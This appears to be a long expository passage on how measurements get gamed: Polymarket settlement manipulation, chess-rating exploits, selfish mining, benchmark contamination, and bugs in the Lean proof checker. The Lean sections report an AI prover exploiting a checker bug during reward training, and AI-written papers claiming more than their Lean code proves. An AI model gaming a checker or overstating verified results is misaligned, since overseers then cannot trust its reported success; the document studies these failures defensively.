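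*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found signs that some traders moved the price of Bitcoin to win these bets. Kumar and Seppi had described the mechanism in 1992. It is the wheat trader's scheme from the last section, timed for just before settlement, and the trader needs no information about what the good is worth. In Kumar and Seppi's model, uninformed people who hold the contracts bear the losses.

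Polymarket settled each contract on a single reading of Bitcoin's price at the close, so a trader had to move the price only for an instant. The reading combined prices from many exchanges, but arbitrage keeps those prices close together, so a trader who moved the price on Binance, the largest exchange, could still affect the result. Bitcoin's price changed by only 0.066% in the median five-minute period, so a small push was often enough to move it across the starting price.

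After the contract launched, net order flow on Binance (the difference between buying and selling) jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. The jump was about 3.9 times larger for the 6% of contracts that were still priced between 40 and 60 cents, where pushing Bitcoin's price was most likely to change the winner. A move caused by real news would have lasted, but in those cases about a quarter of Bitcoin's final move reversed within the next ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others.

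Dai and colleagues flagged a period as manipulated if its final burst of orders, relative to the rest of the period, was among the largest tenth. This rule flagged 1,613 of 16,073 periods without using the contract's price or result. When the burst ran against a side priced at 90 cents or more, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in other periods. A contract that costs 8 cents and wins 34% of the time returns, on average, more than four times what the trader paid for it, before subtracting the cost of moving the price.

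The jump is stronger evidence of manipulation than the 34% figure because it appeared with the contract, was largest where it could affect the payout, and partly reversed afterwards. The 34% figure doesn't prove intent, since any large late order can move Bitcoin and change the result, whatever its purpose. The bursts were also split almost evenly between helping and hurting the favourite, as one would expect if many had nothing to do with Polymarket.

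It seems unlikely that the single burst of Bitcoin orders at the end came from dealers protecting themselves against losses on contracts they had sold. A nearly decided contract barely responds to a small change in Bitcoin's price, so its seller has little risk to cover. Dealers would also probably build up such protection gradually.

Dai and colleagues could see every trade on Polymarket but not who had placed the orders on Binance, so they inferred the manipulators from their profits. They counted an account as a manipulator if it had traded in at least five flagged periods and earned at least $2,000 in them. Of about 243,000 accounts, 821 qualified. Together these accounts gained $8.2 million in flagged periods and about $90,000 in all other periods. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the flagged periods, and professional dealers lost most of the rest.

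Any group chosen for its profits will look successful, and some of the 821 may just have been lucky, so the total is more useful as a rough estimate of how much money changed hands than as proof against any particular account.

In the paper's model, manipulation also loses money for contract buyers who never deal with a manipulator. Bitcoin dealers know that a late purchase may be an attempt to move the price, so they raise the price less in response. That gives bitcoin buyers a better deal, but it also makes genuine late buying less likely to lift the price above its starting level. In one example, a contract that costs 50 cents pays out only 47% of the time.

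Manipulators made Bitcoin easier to trade, much as in Hanson and Oprea's model, but they made its price at settlement less informative. Traders who knew the price was wrong had only seconds to respond, and a recovery ten seconds later didn't help anyone whose bet had already lost.

### Averaging the settlement price

Bloomberg reported an early version of these findings on 15 July 2026, and Polymarket announced a new rule two weeks later. The five-minute contract settled on Bitcoin's average price over 30 seconds for a week, and since 14 August it has used the average over 60 seconds.

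Pushing a price for ten seconds moves a 60-second average only a sixth as much as it moves a single reading. To move the average as much as the single reading, a trader must push the price six times as far or keep pushing for the whole minute, which gives others time to respond. If losses grow with the square of the distortion, as in the wheat example, pushing six times as far costs 36 times as much.

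The table shows how often the less likely side won, depending on the favourite's price before settlement and on whether there was a large final burst of orders against the favourite.

| Favourite's price | Feb–Apr, normal periods | Feb–Apr, burst against favourite | Aug–Oct, normal periods | Aug–Oct, burst against favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 41.4% | 65.4% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| 60–70 cents | 29.1% | 68.3% | 32.9% | 16.0% |
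| 70–80 cents | 17.7% | 54.3% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| 80–90 cents | 8.7% | 54.4% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| 90–100 cents | 1.0% | 34.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

Under the new rule, a late burst of trading no longer helped the side it backed. The extra order flow in undecided contracts also disappeared, and Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had spread their trading over the full minute. Bursts as large as those flagged earlier still occurred in 6.2% of periods, compared with 10.3% just before the change, so many of the flagged bursts had probably been ordinary trading.

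The manipulators' profits also fell. In the 79 days before the change, 921 accounts met the test for manipulators and made $7.4 million in flagged periods. In the 79 days after it, they made $8,000 in such periods. Some of this fall was to be expected, because accounts picked for an unusually good run tend to do worse later even if the rules don't change. The results in the table are better evidence that the repair worked, since they don't depend on which accounts had made money.

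A longer contract may also help, because Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price. On Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, the jump in final order flow was only about 7%, with no detectable reversal. But if Bitcoin moves roughly at random, tripling the length reduces the chance of a very close finish by only about 40%, so the extra length probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The fifteen-minute figures also come from the months before the five-minute launch, when fewer traders may have known the trick.

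American law already requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Polymarket changed its rule only after outsiders published evidence of the problem, and 79 days is a short time to test whether traders can get around the new rule.

### Changing the event or the report

Some traders can change the event itself. Suppose an employee buys 1,000 contracts at 20 cents each, and each pays $1 if a product launch is late. By delaying the launch, the employee turns $200 into $1,000. The price then rises to $1 and looks like an excellent forecast, although the bet caused the delay that the company was using the market to predict. Averaging prices doesn't prevent this. The company would need to bar people who control the launch from betting on it, or keep the stakes too small to influence them.

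It can be easier to corrupt the report of an event. In April 2026 France's weather service complained to police about suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, near Paris, whose readings decided bets on Polymarket. A bet could pay out on a warm reading from one instrument even if the city was no warmer. An operator can reduce this risk by using several instruments, for much the same reason that averaging prices over a minute is safer than using a single price.

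Insiders who trade on secret information usually make the price more accurate, and don't distort it in this way. In January 2026 a recently opened Polymarket account made about $400,000 from bets that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, placed shortly before American forces captured him. American prosecutors later charged a soldier with using classified information to make such bets. The bets improved the forecast, but the people on the other side lost money, and a sudden rise in the price could have revealed the raid in advance.

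Too much insider trading may also damage the market over time. Dai and colleagues cite 2026 research on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi in which a small group of sophisticated traders takes most of the gains, which come from ordinary traders' losses. If ordinary traders conclude that they are usually betting against insiders, they may leave. Without their losses to profit from, other traders would not find it worthwhile to do research.

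### Why good calibration isn't enough

Prediction markets still have a good record overall. Dai and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Diercks, Katz and Wright that supports the accuracy of Kalshi's contracts on economic statistics. Rasooly and Rozzi report that events priced near 40% on Manifold have happened about 40% of the time. Manifold also did better than older prediction markets at forecasting the 2022 American midterm elections, and its Brier scores were only slightly worse than Metaculus's.

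A well-calibrated price may still be uninformative. If Bitcoin is equally likely to rise or fall over five minutes, a market that prices every new contract at 50 cents is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which ones will win.

A market can also look well calibrated when its prices have been manipulated. Suppose someone has pushed half the contracts priced at 50% up from a correct price of 45%, and the other half down from a correct price of 55%. On average the events still happen 50% of the time, so the market looks perfectly calibrated even though every price is wrong by 5 points. The average Brier penalty rises by only 0.0025. Rasooly and Rozzi could detect pushes of this size because they had made the bets themselves and knew which markets they had moved in each direction.

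Manipulation that always favours the less likely side doesn't cancel out, but it may be too rare to be noticeable. Between February and April 2026, traders placed late bursts of orders against 304 of Polymarket's near-certain favourites. About 104 of those favourites lost, compared with about three at the normal rate. The effect was large for people who held those contracts, but the losing favourites made up fewer than 1% of the 16,073 contracts in the study.

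## What makes the result of a contest hard to fake?

A contest result is hard to fake when the rules make clear who won and somebody with a stake in the outcome can easily check it. In chess the opponent can check, in Bitcoin everyone else running a computer on the network can, and in a test with hidden answers the organiser can. People have had more success attacking things built on the results, such as ratings, payments and leaderboards, or using forbidden means to get real results, than faking the results themselves.

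### How a chess rating works

A chess player can't achieve checkmate through persuasion, and the opponent has a strong incentive to exploit weak moves. A rating combines the results of many games into a number that can be used to predict the result of the next game.

The International Chess Federation, known as FIDE, uses a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. It converts D, the difference between two players' ratings, into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

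E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

FIDE actually reads the expected score from a table, which this formula closely approximates, according to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*. After the game, each player's rating changes by

K × (actual score − expected score).

K controls how fast ratings move. FIDE (2023) sets it at 20 for most established players and 10 for those who have reached 2400.

Suppose a player rated 2000 beats one rated 2200, and K is 20 for both. The weaker player's expected score was 0.24, so they gain 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points and the opponent loses 15.2. If the favourite had won, they would have gained only 4.8 points and the weaker player would have lost 4.8.

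Ratings predict results because errors in them tend to shrink as players play more games. A player who is 100 points stronger than their rating will score about 64% against opponents with the same rating, rather than the 50% their ratings predict. They therefore gain about 2.8 points a game at first, and less as their rating approaches their strength.

Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, compared expected and actual scores at the US Opens of 1973 to 1975. If the differences followed a bell curve, 68.2% of scores should have been within one standard deviation of the prediction, and 68.7% were. But juniors rated under 1700 gained an average of 31 points at these events, while adults rated over 1700 lost 11. Ratings lag behind the strength of players who are improving quickly, so their opponents lose rating points.

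### Raising a rating without playing better

If everyone's rating is accurate, a player can't expect to gain points by choosing weak opponents, because the expected score rises to match. To gain points without improving, a player has to find games where the expected score is wrong.

Until October 2025, FIDE's own rules let strong players gain rating points by playing much weaker opponents. The rules treated any rating gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400, which capped the favourite's expected score at 92%. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes the statistician Jeff Sonas, who found 199 games in which players rated 2600 to 2799 met opponents rated below 2000. The favourites scored 96.5%. With a K-factor of 10, they could expect to gain about 0.45 rating points per game without getting better at chess.

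In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, gained nine points from 11 wins over much weaker players. FIDE then removed the 400-point cap on rating gaps for players rated 2650 or more. Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said that at least five others at that level had regularly played such events, according to *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025). The change overcorrected. FIDE's table gives an expected score of 100% for gaps above 735 points, so a favourite who scores 96.5% at such a gap now loses about 0.35 points per game. Nakamura soon won a tournament with 5½ points out of 6 but lost 3.4 rating points, as *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) reported.

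Nakamura was mainly trying to qualify for the Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title. One place went to the highest-rated player who had not already qualified, provided they had played 40 games. *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) explains that he needed games to reach that number, and easy games counted.

The same Candidates place had caused trouble in December 2023, when organisers in Chartres set up matches between Alireza Firouzja, rated 2750, and three veterans with an average rating of 2497. FIDE questioned whether the purpose was to lift his rating, and warned that it might not count the games. At that gap, he would gain about 1.9 points for a win and lose 3.1 for a draw, so the matches would help only if the veterans were overrated, didn't try, or had a bad week. After the matches, he was still just short of the rating he needed. He then won all seven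 games at an open tournament in Rouen. *Firouzja Overtakes Wesley So To Grab Candidates Rating Spot* reported that this would put him ahead even if the matches weren't counted.

Sutovsky later called the requirements "easy to game", according to Firstpost's *FIDE plans to remove ratings pathway after Carlsen's comment on Nakamura* (2025). In July 2026 FIDE abolished the rating place for the 2028 Candidates, so players must qualify through competition results. The rating formula did not change, but players have less to gain by exploiting it.

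Closed pools of players allow much larger errors. Elo's system measures only differences between players, so adding 500 points to every rating in an isolated group wouldn't change any expected scores, and no game within the group would reveal the mistake. Grinberg's *Killer Bloodgood* describes how Claude Bloodgood, a prisoner in Virginia, played 3,174 games in 699 prison tournaments over about five years. By the end of 1996 his rating was 2712, high enough to qualify for the US Championship. Outsiders who had played him thought he was closer to 1700. Grinberg thinks Bloodgood probably manipulated the system, while Bloodgood blamed the way the American federation ran it. The federation investigated and didn't invite him to the championship.

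A chess result also depends on both players wanting to win. Some tournaments offer prizes to players below a certain rating, which gives strong players a reason to lose games elsewhere first to lower their rating and qualify. *FIDE Bans Former Chinese Chess Prodigy For Sandbagging* reports that FIDE banned a player for six months after 13 straight losses and a 400-point rating fall in a year, and that this was probably its first penalty for losing on purpose.

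### Real results by forbidden means

If two chess players agree in advance who will win, the result is false because they didn't really compete. If a player secretly follows a computer's advice, the checkmate is real and the opponent tried their best to prevent it. More careful scorekeeping won't catch this kind of cheating, so officials have to watch how people play.

In 1988 Ben Johnson won the Olympic 100 metres in 9.79 seconds, then tested positive for a steroid and lost the gold medal. His time was accurate, and only the drug test exposed the cheating.

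Drug testing catches only some doping. Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed athletes at the 2011 World Championships with a method that hid each person's answer, and estimated that about 44% had doped in the past year. Roughly one in 200 drug tests at the event came back positive. The estimate depends on athletes following the survey's instructions, but even a much lower figure would mean that tests missed most doping.

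A phone can now run a chess program stronger than any human player. In 2025 FIDE upheld a cheating verdict against the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko, in a case that began with a phone at the Spanish Team Championship. FIDE banned him for three years, with one year suspended, and he became only the fourth player to lose the grandmaster title, according to *FIDE Strips Shevchenko Of GM Title, Upholds 3-Year Ban In Cheating Case*.

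Cheating is easier online, where nobody can search the player. Chess.com closed 152,000 accounts for fair-play violations in January 2026, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026), which gives the share of active users whose accounts were closed for cheating as 0.52%.

Chess.com has also looked for cheats by comparing players' scores with expectations, as *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* describes. Over a year of this weekly event for titled players, 674 people did suspiciously well at least once, and Chess.com eventually closed 3.6% of their accounts (about 24) for cheating in the event. Among the other 3,666 players, it closed 0.7% (about 26). Players with a suspiciously high score were about five times as likely to be caught cheating, but about half of those caught never had such a score, and most players with one were never found to have cheated.

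Public accusations based on such suspicions can also do harm. In July 2026 FIDE banned the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik for two years, with one year suspended, for the way he made allegations about other players.

### Bitcoin's proof of work

Bitcoin has no central bookkeeper. Instead, computers called miners compete to add the next block, a batch of payments, to a shared record, and the winner receives a reward in bitcoins. A block counts only if its hash, a 256-bit number computed from its contents, is below a target. Any change to the block changes the hash unpredictably, so miners keep changing a spare field in the block and recomputing the hash until it is low enough.

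Suppose the target requires the first k bits of the hash to be zero. Each try then has a one in 2ᵏ chance of succeeding, the same as k coins all landing heads. Finding a valid block takes about 2ᵏ tries on average, or about a million when k = 20, but anyone can check it with a single calculation.

Bitcoin miners have had a strong financial reason to find a shortcut since the early 2010s. They moved from ordinary processors to graphics cards, and then to chips that only compute the hashes used in mining. The best-known trick, AsicBoost, reuses part of one calculation in the next and saves perhaps a fifth of the work. These changes made hashing cheaper, but nobody is known to have found a way to produce valid blocks without it.

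The software also adjusts to faster machines. Every 2,016 blocks, it compares the time those blocks took with the intended two weeks. If miners have doubled their speed, the blocks take one week and the software halves the target, which makes each block twice as hard to find. In 2009 a block took about four billion (2³²) tries. In 2025 the network's estimated speed passed 10²¹ hashes a second, or about 2⁷⁹ tries for each ten-minute block. Sixteen years of optimisation had made a block more than 100 trillion times harder to find, but checking it still took only one hash.

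The rule for sharing out rewards is weaker. Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed that a group of miners can sometimes earn more than its fair share by hiding blocks. This is selfish mining:

1. The group finds a block and keeps it secret.
2. It starts work on the next block while everyone else is still trying to replace the one it has hidden.
3. When the others start to catch up, it publishes its longer chain.
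4. The network accepts the longest chain and discards the others' blocks, so their work earns nothing.

A group that loses every tie between equally long chains profits from the scheme once it has more than a third of the computing power. With 40%, it would get about 48% of the rewards, according to Eyal and Sirer's formula. A group that wins every tie can profit at any size. Eyal and Sirer proposed a software change that would raise the minimum profitable size from zero to a quarter of the computing power.

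Selfish mining wastes some of the group's own blocks too, so at first the group earns less per hour than it would by mining honestly. It profits only after the software responds to the slower arrival of blocks by making them easier to find. Every block still has a valid hash. The attack exploits the assumption that a miner's share of accepted blocks matches its share of the work.

A run of valid blocks proves that somebody did an enormous amount of computing. Bitcoin's security depends on this work, because anyone who wants to rewrite old payments has to redo it. The hashes have no other value, and they don't show whether the security is worth the electricity.

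### Tests with hidden answers

Bitcoin's puzzle has an answer that anyone can check, but many scientific questions don't. An organiser can still run a fair contest if they hold answers that the contestants can't get.

CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers choose proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, or are about to work out, so teams can't look up the answers. Teams receive only each protein's sequence of building blocks and submit a predicted shape. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. Biologists then used its predictions to interpret experimental data that they had been unable to interpret for years, which is good evidence from outside the contest that the score tracked real skill.

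Kaggle, the data-science platform, usually splits its hidden data in two. Throughout the contest, a public leaderboard shows contestants' scores on one part. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the winner is whoever scores highest on the other part, which is kept secret.

The second set is necessary because each public score reveals a little about the answers. Suppose the public part has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and a contestant knows nothing about them. The best of 1,000 random entries will score about 51.6%. But the contestant can keep every entry that scores above 50%, reverse the answers in every entry that scores below it, and submit the majority answer to each question. That scores about 60%, although it will get only 50% of new questions right. With 100 entries instead of 1,000, the same method scores about 53%. Limiting entries therefore reduces how much contestants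 can learn about the answers, and a final test on fresh data removes the benefit of what they learned.

In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little overfitting, where scores reflect the particular test questions more than real skill. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), public rankings predicted the private ones remarkably well. One reason may be that the prize depended on the private score, so contestants had nothing to gain by overfitting to the public one, though a prize for first place still encourages risky entries, as in forecasting contests. Another may be that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand entries give far fewer than a thousand independent chances to score well by luck.

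When Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a widely used test of image recognition, models kept nearly the same order, but their accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. A heavily used test may still rank models correctly even when their scores overstate how well they would do on new images.

### Public AI benchmarks since 2019

Those results are weak evidence about today's language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text from the internet. If a test and its answers are online, the training data may include them. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen without a leaderboard or repeated entries, so limiting entries can't prevent it.

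SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests models on fixing real faults in public software, and developers were reporting scores near 80% on it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes OpenAI's announcement in February 2026 that it would stop using the benchmark. Models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

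The 59.4% rate applies only to the audited problems, which were ones the model struggled with. The flawed ones still make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A model that passes tests that reject correct solutions may well have seen the expected answers, so near the top of the scale a higher score can be a sign of memorisation rather than skill.

A replacement, SWE-bench Pro, includes private company code. When it was released, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith caution that the new tasks were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap, and nobody knows how much.

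Contamination is hard to rule out in general. In one check, researchers hid a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and asked models to fill it in. Knowing the subject doesn't help much with guessing the exact wording of a wrong answer, so models that reproduced it had probably seen the question. But Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no detection method works reliably in all cases.

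Fresh questions are a better defence, but they are expensive. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and using each for only one round, after which developers can practise on it. Scores from different rounds are then hard to compare unless some models are tested on both sets.

Developers can fake a good result even on fresh questions if they can enter as often as they like. On Chatbot Arena, people type in their own questions and vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the site turns the votes into a rating much like a chess player's. New questions arrive constantly, so there is no fixed list of answers to memorise. But Landgrebe and Smith report that Singh and colleagues found some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result.

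Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions and chance moves each rating by about 10 points. The highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average, even if every vote is honest. Publishing all ten ratings would let readers account for luck, and retesting the winner on new votes would remove most of it. The site's voters may also prefer a persuasive answer to a correct one, and neither step would fix that.

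## Can a computer-checked proof be gamed?

Someone can game a computer-checked proof by exploiting a bug in the program that checks it. In July 2026, an invalid disproof of a famous conjecture passed two separate checking programs, and developers wrote a fix within an hour of the bug report. A more common problem is a correct proof of the wrong statement. No checking program can detect this, because the proof itself is valid.

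### How a proof assistant works

A published proof leaves out steps that readers can fill in for themselves, and referees sometimes miss a gap that nobody could fill. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof includes every step, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, and that a computer usually checks the steps because there are so many. Referees spent about four years on his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, and were still only 99% certain that it was correct. This gave him good reason to want a formal proof, which he and his colleagues completed in 2014.

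Proof assistants are programs that check formal proofs. Mathematicians have adopted Lean, which dates from 2013, more widely than any other proof assistant, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, thinks they like it most because it lets them work with people they have never met.

Lean treats each statement as a type, a label that fixes what kind of object something is, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Giving it a proof of C instead produces an error, just as adding a number to a word does in a spreadsheet. A long proof consists of many nested functions like this one. To check it, a computer works out the type of every piece and compares the type of the whole with the statement it is supposed to prove.

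The kernel is the part of Lean that checks proofs. Other parts help people write proofs, for example by searching for missing steps. These parts are large and sometimes wrong, but their errors shouldn't matter because the kernel checks whatever they produce. In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) argue that a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs is a natural fit for mathematics done with AI.

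Anyone who accepts a Lean proof is relying on Lean's kernel and on the formal statement meaning what they think it means. They also need to know what the proof assumes. Lean has three standard axioms, and authors can add their own or mark a gap with "sorry". A standard command lists the axioms and gaps behind a theorem.

A computer-checked proof is close to an ideal measure of whether a statement follows from the axioms. A proof with a million steps and one mistake fails, and a famous author or a persuasive style makes no difference. Checking a proof also takes far less work than finding one, as with Bitcoin's blocks, though it can still require a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard reports that he ran out of memory when he tried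 to check it on his own machine, and that Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes.

### AI-written proofs

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It withdrew three because of a sign error, and Xena Project notes that none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean helps prevent errors. The three withdrawals count as one case because they share the same error, and a paper chosen at random had about a 55% chance of having no Lean code.

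In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. Both came with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog.

Developers also use Lean to train AI systems, rewarding a model whenever Lean accepts its proof. This tests the software much harder than mathematicians did. A mathematician who finds a bug will probably report it, whereas training reinforces any proof that Lean accepts, including one that exploits a bug.

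DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model released in 2025, benefited from a bug of this kind. One version of Lean had a flaw outside the kernel that let some unfinished proofs through without a warning. A Lean user noticed that several proofs in DeepSeek's paper were invalid for this reason. In a discussion started by Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Niels Voss recalls that a later version of Lean had already removed the flaw, apparently by accident, and that the command for listing assumptions would have exposed the bad proofs.

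Vamshi and Yang's *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) later measured how often this happened on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems. They examined the assumptions behind every proof that had passed the usual checks and rejected those that depended on a gap. The table shows how many of DeepSeek's successes they rejected, both when the model wrote whole proofs and when a search program guided it.

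| Attempts per problem | Whole proofs | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 | 11 |
| 128 | 8 | 19 |

Both methods produced more invalid successes when given more attempts. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the higher numbers in the last column to the search program.

The model didn't need to plan any deception to exploit the bug. In *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025), a discussion prompted by the DeepSeek case, Jason Rute describes how a model can find a bug while trying millions of things at random and then learn to keep using it. Another participant wasn't sure whether the bug had made the model worse or only inflated its reported results. The reply was that sometimes outputting invalid proofs does make a model worse, and that better feedback could have taught it to find valid ones.

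Rute asked for an official tool that would compare a submitted proof with a statement written by someone else. By October 2025 Lean's developers had one, called comparator. A trusted person first writes the statement. Comparator then processes the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code should do no harm. Outside the sandbox, it runs the finished proof through the kernel and an optional second checker, and checks that the theorem matches the original statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* calls this the "gold standard" and recommends it for proof competitions and "unaligned AI". It classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

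### Two kernel bugs in July 2026

A bug in the kernel is more serious than the one that helped DeepSeek's model, because every other safeguard depends on the kernel. If the kernel accepts a proof of a contradiction, it will also accept a proof of any other statement, since in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug of this kind, which could make the kernel accept any theorem. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The bug could be exploited only by hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had cruder ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator.

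Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found a number that doesn't reach 1. Kumar's proof contained no "sorry", but the kernel accepted it only because of another kernel bug.

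According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released a corrected version the same day. De Moura, who created Lean, stresses that the programmers had left out a check and that the theory behind Lean was sound.

The other checkers did badly.

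| Checker | What happened |
|---|---|
| Comparator | The bug worked here too |
| nanoda, an independent kernel | It didn't have this bug, but a week-old version accepted the disproof because of a different one |
| lean4lean, a kernel whose developers are trying to prove it correct | It had the same bug, because its authors had copied that part of the official kernel's design |

The bug in nanoda had been public for about a week and was already fixed in the current version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. The developer Joachim Breitner has suggested that both bugs were discovered at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them.

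De Moura concludes that checking with a second kernel still works if people keep both up to date, since this disproof needed two unrelated bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, is more sceptical in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026). He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. He also thinks Lean's kernel does too much, though he acknowledges that Isabelle has had bugs of its own.

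A second checker gives less protection against a determined search than against accidents. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one flawed proof in a thousand, and their bugs are unrelated. An honest mistake then gets past both about one time in a million. That figure doesn't apply to somebody who knows both bugs and writes a proof that uses them together, as the Collatz disproof did. An attacker still has to find another bug to get past the second checker.

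More bugs were fixed in August. Some affected comparator users who relied on the official kernel alone, but not those who also used an outside checker such as nanoda, according to release notes in the Lean Language Reference. This is better evidence for independent checkers than Paulson had in July, although it doesn't show that one ever stopped a bad proof.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) describes a flaw outside the kernel that affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The flaw let Lean mark a few nonsensical lines as a checked proof of Fermat's theorem. Trail of Bits, a security company, found it while testing a code-review method with an AI model, and a patch was ready when the company published.

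Lean now comes with four extra kernels, and one command runs a proof through all of them (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote one of them under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that the kernel never accepts a contradiction. That proof assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent. The argument is also slightly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the new kernel itself, but a bug in the software that compiles and runs the kernel could still cause errors. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate the kernel into Rust, a different programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to recur.

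### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena Project gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. This mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement unless Lean's kernel has a bug, and the failed attempts would soon reveal the problem.

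A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a theorem begins "for every number both less than 0 and greater than 0", anything that follows is true, because there are no such numbers. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes automatic checks for statements like this. Lean's conventions can have a similar effect. *ProofVMM* (2026) warns that Lean functions return a default value where mathematicians would say there is no answer. For example, dividing 1 by 0 in Lean gives 0, so a statement about division may hold at zero for a reason its author didn't intend.

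*The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper with Lean code, treats empty statements, where no object fits the definitions, as the most important problem that a successful check can't rule out. The mathematicians had also assumed some results from earlier papers. To test the definitions and these assumptions, they told an AI agent to prove something stronger than they thought possible, or to find a counterexample to one of the borrowed results. After several hours it hadn't proved the stronger result, but it had found wrong claims in two of the earlier papers. The researchers then began replacing the borrowed results with formal proofs. Optimisation pressure served as a test here, because an agent searching for impossible results would have had a good chance of finding one if the definitions had been badly wrong.

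The public description of a proof may also go beyond what the Lean code proves. Among 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary. OpenAI never said the code covered everything. In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland audited 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all the files, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

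On 5 December 2026 OpenAI released papers about exotic four-dimensional spheres, which have the same topology as the ordinary one but a different smooth structure. The Lean theorem establishes that at least one exists, which is enough to refute the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many, but Lean did not check that claim, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains.

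Even when the formal statement matches the written theorem, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty argument into Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean verified the theorem but not the written argument.

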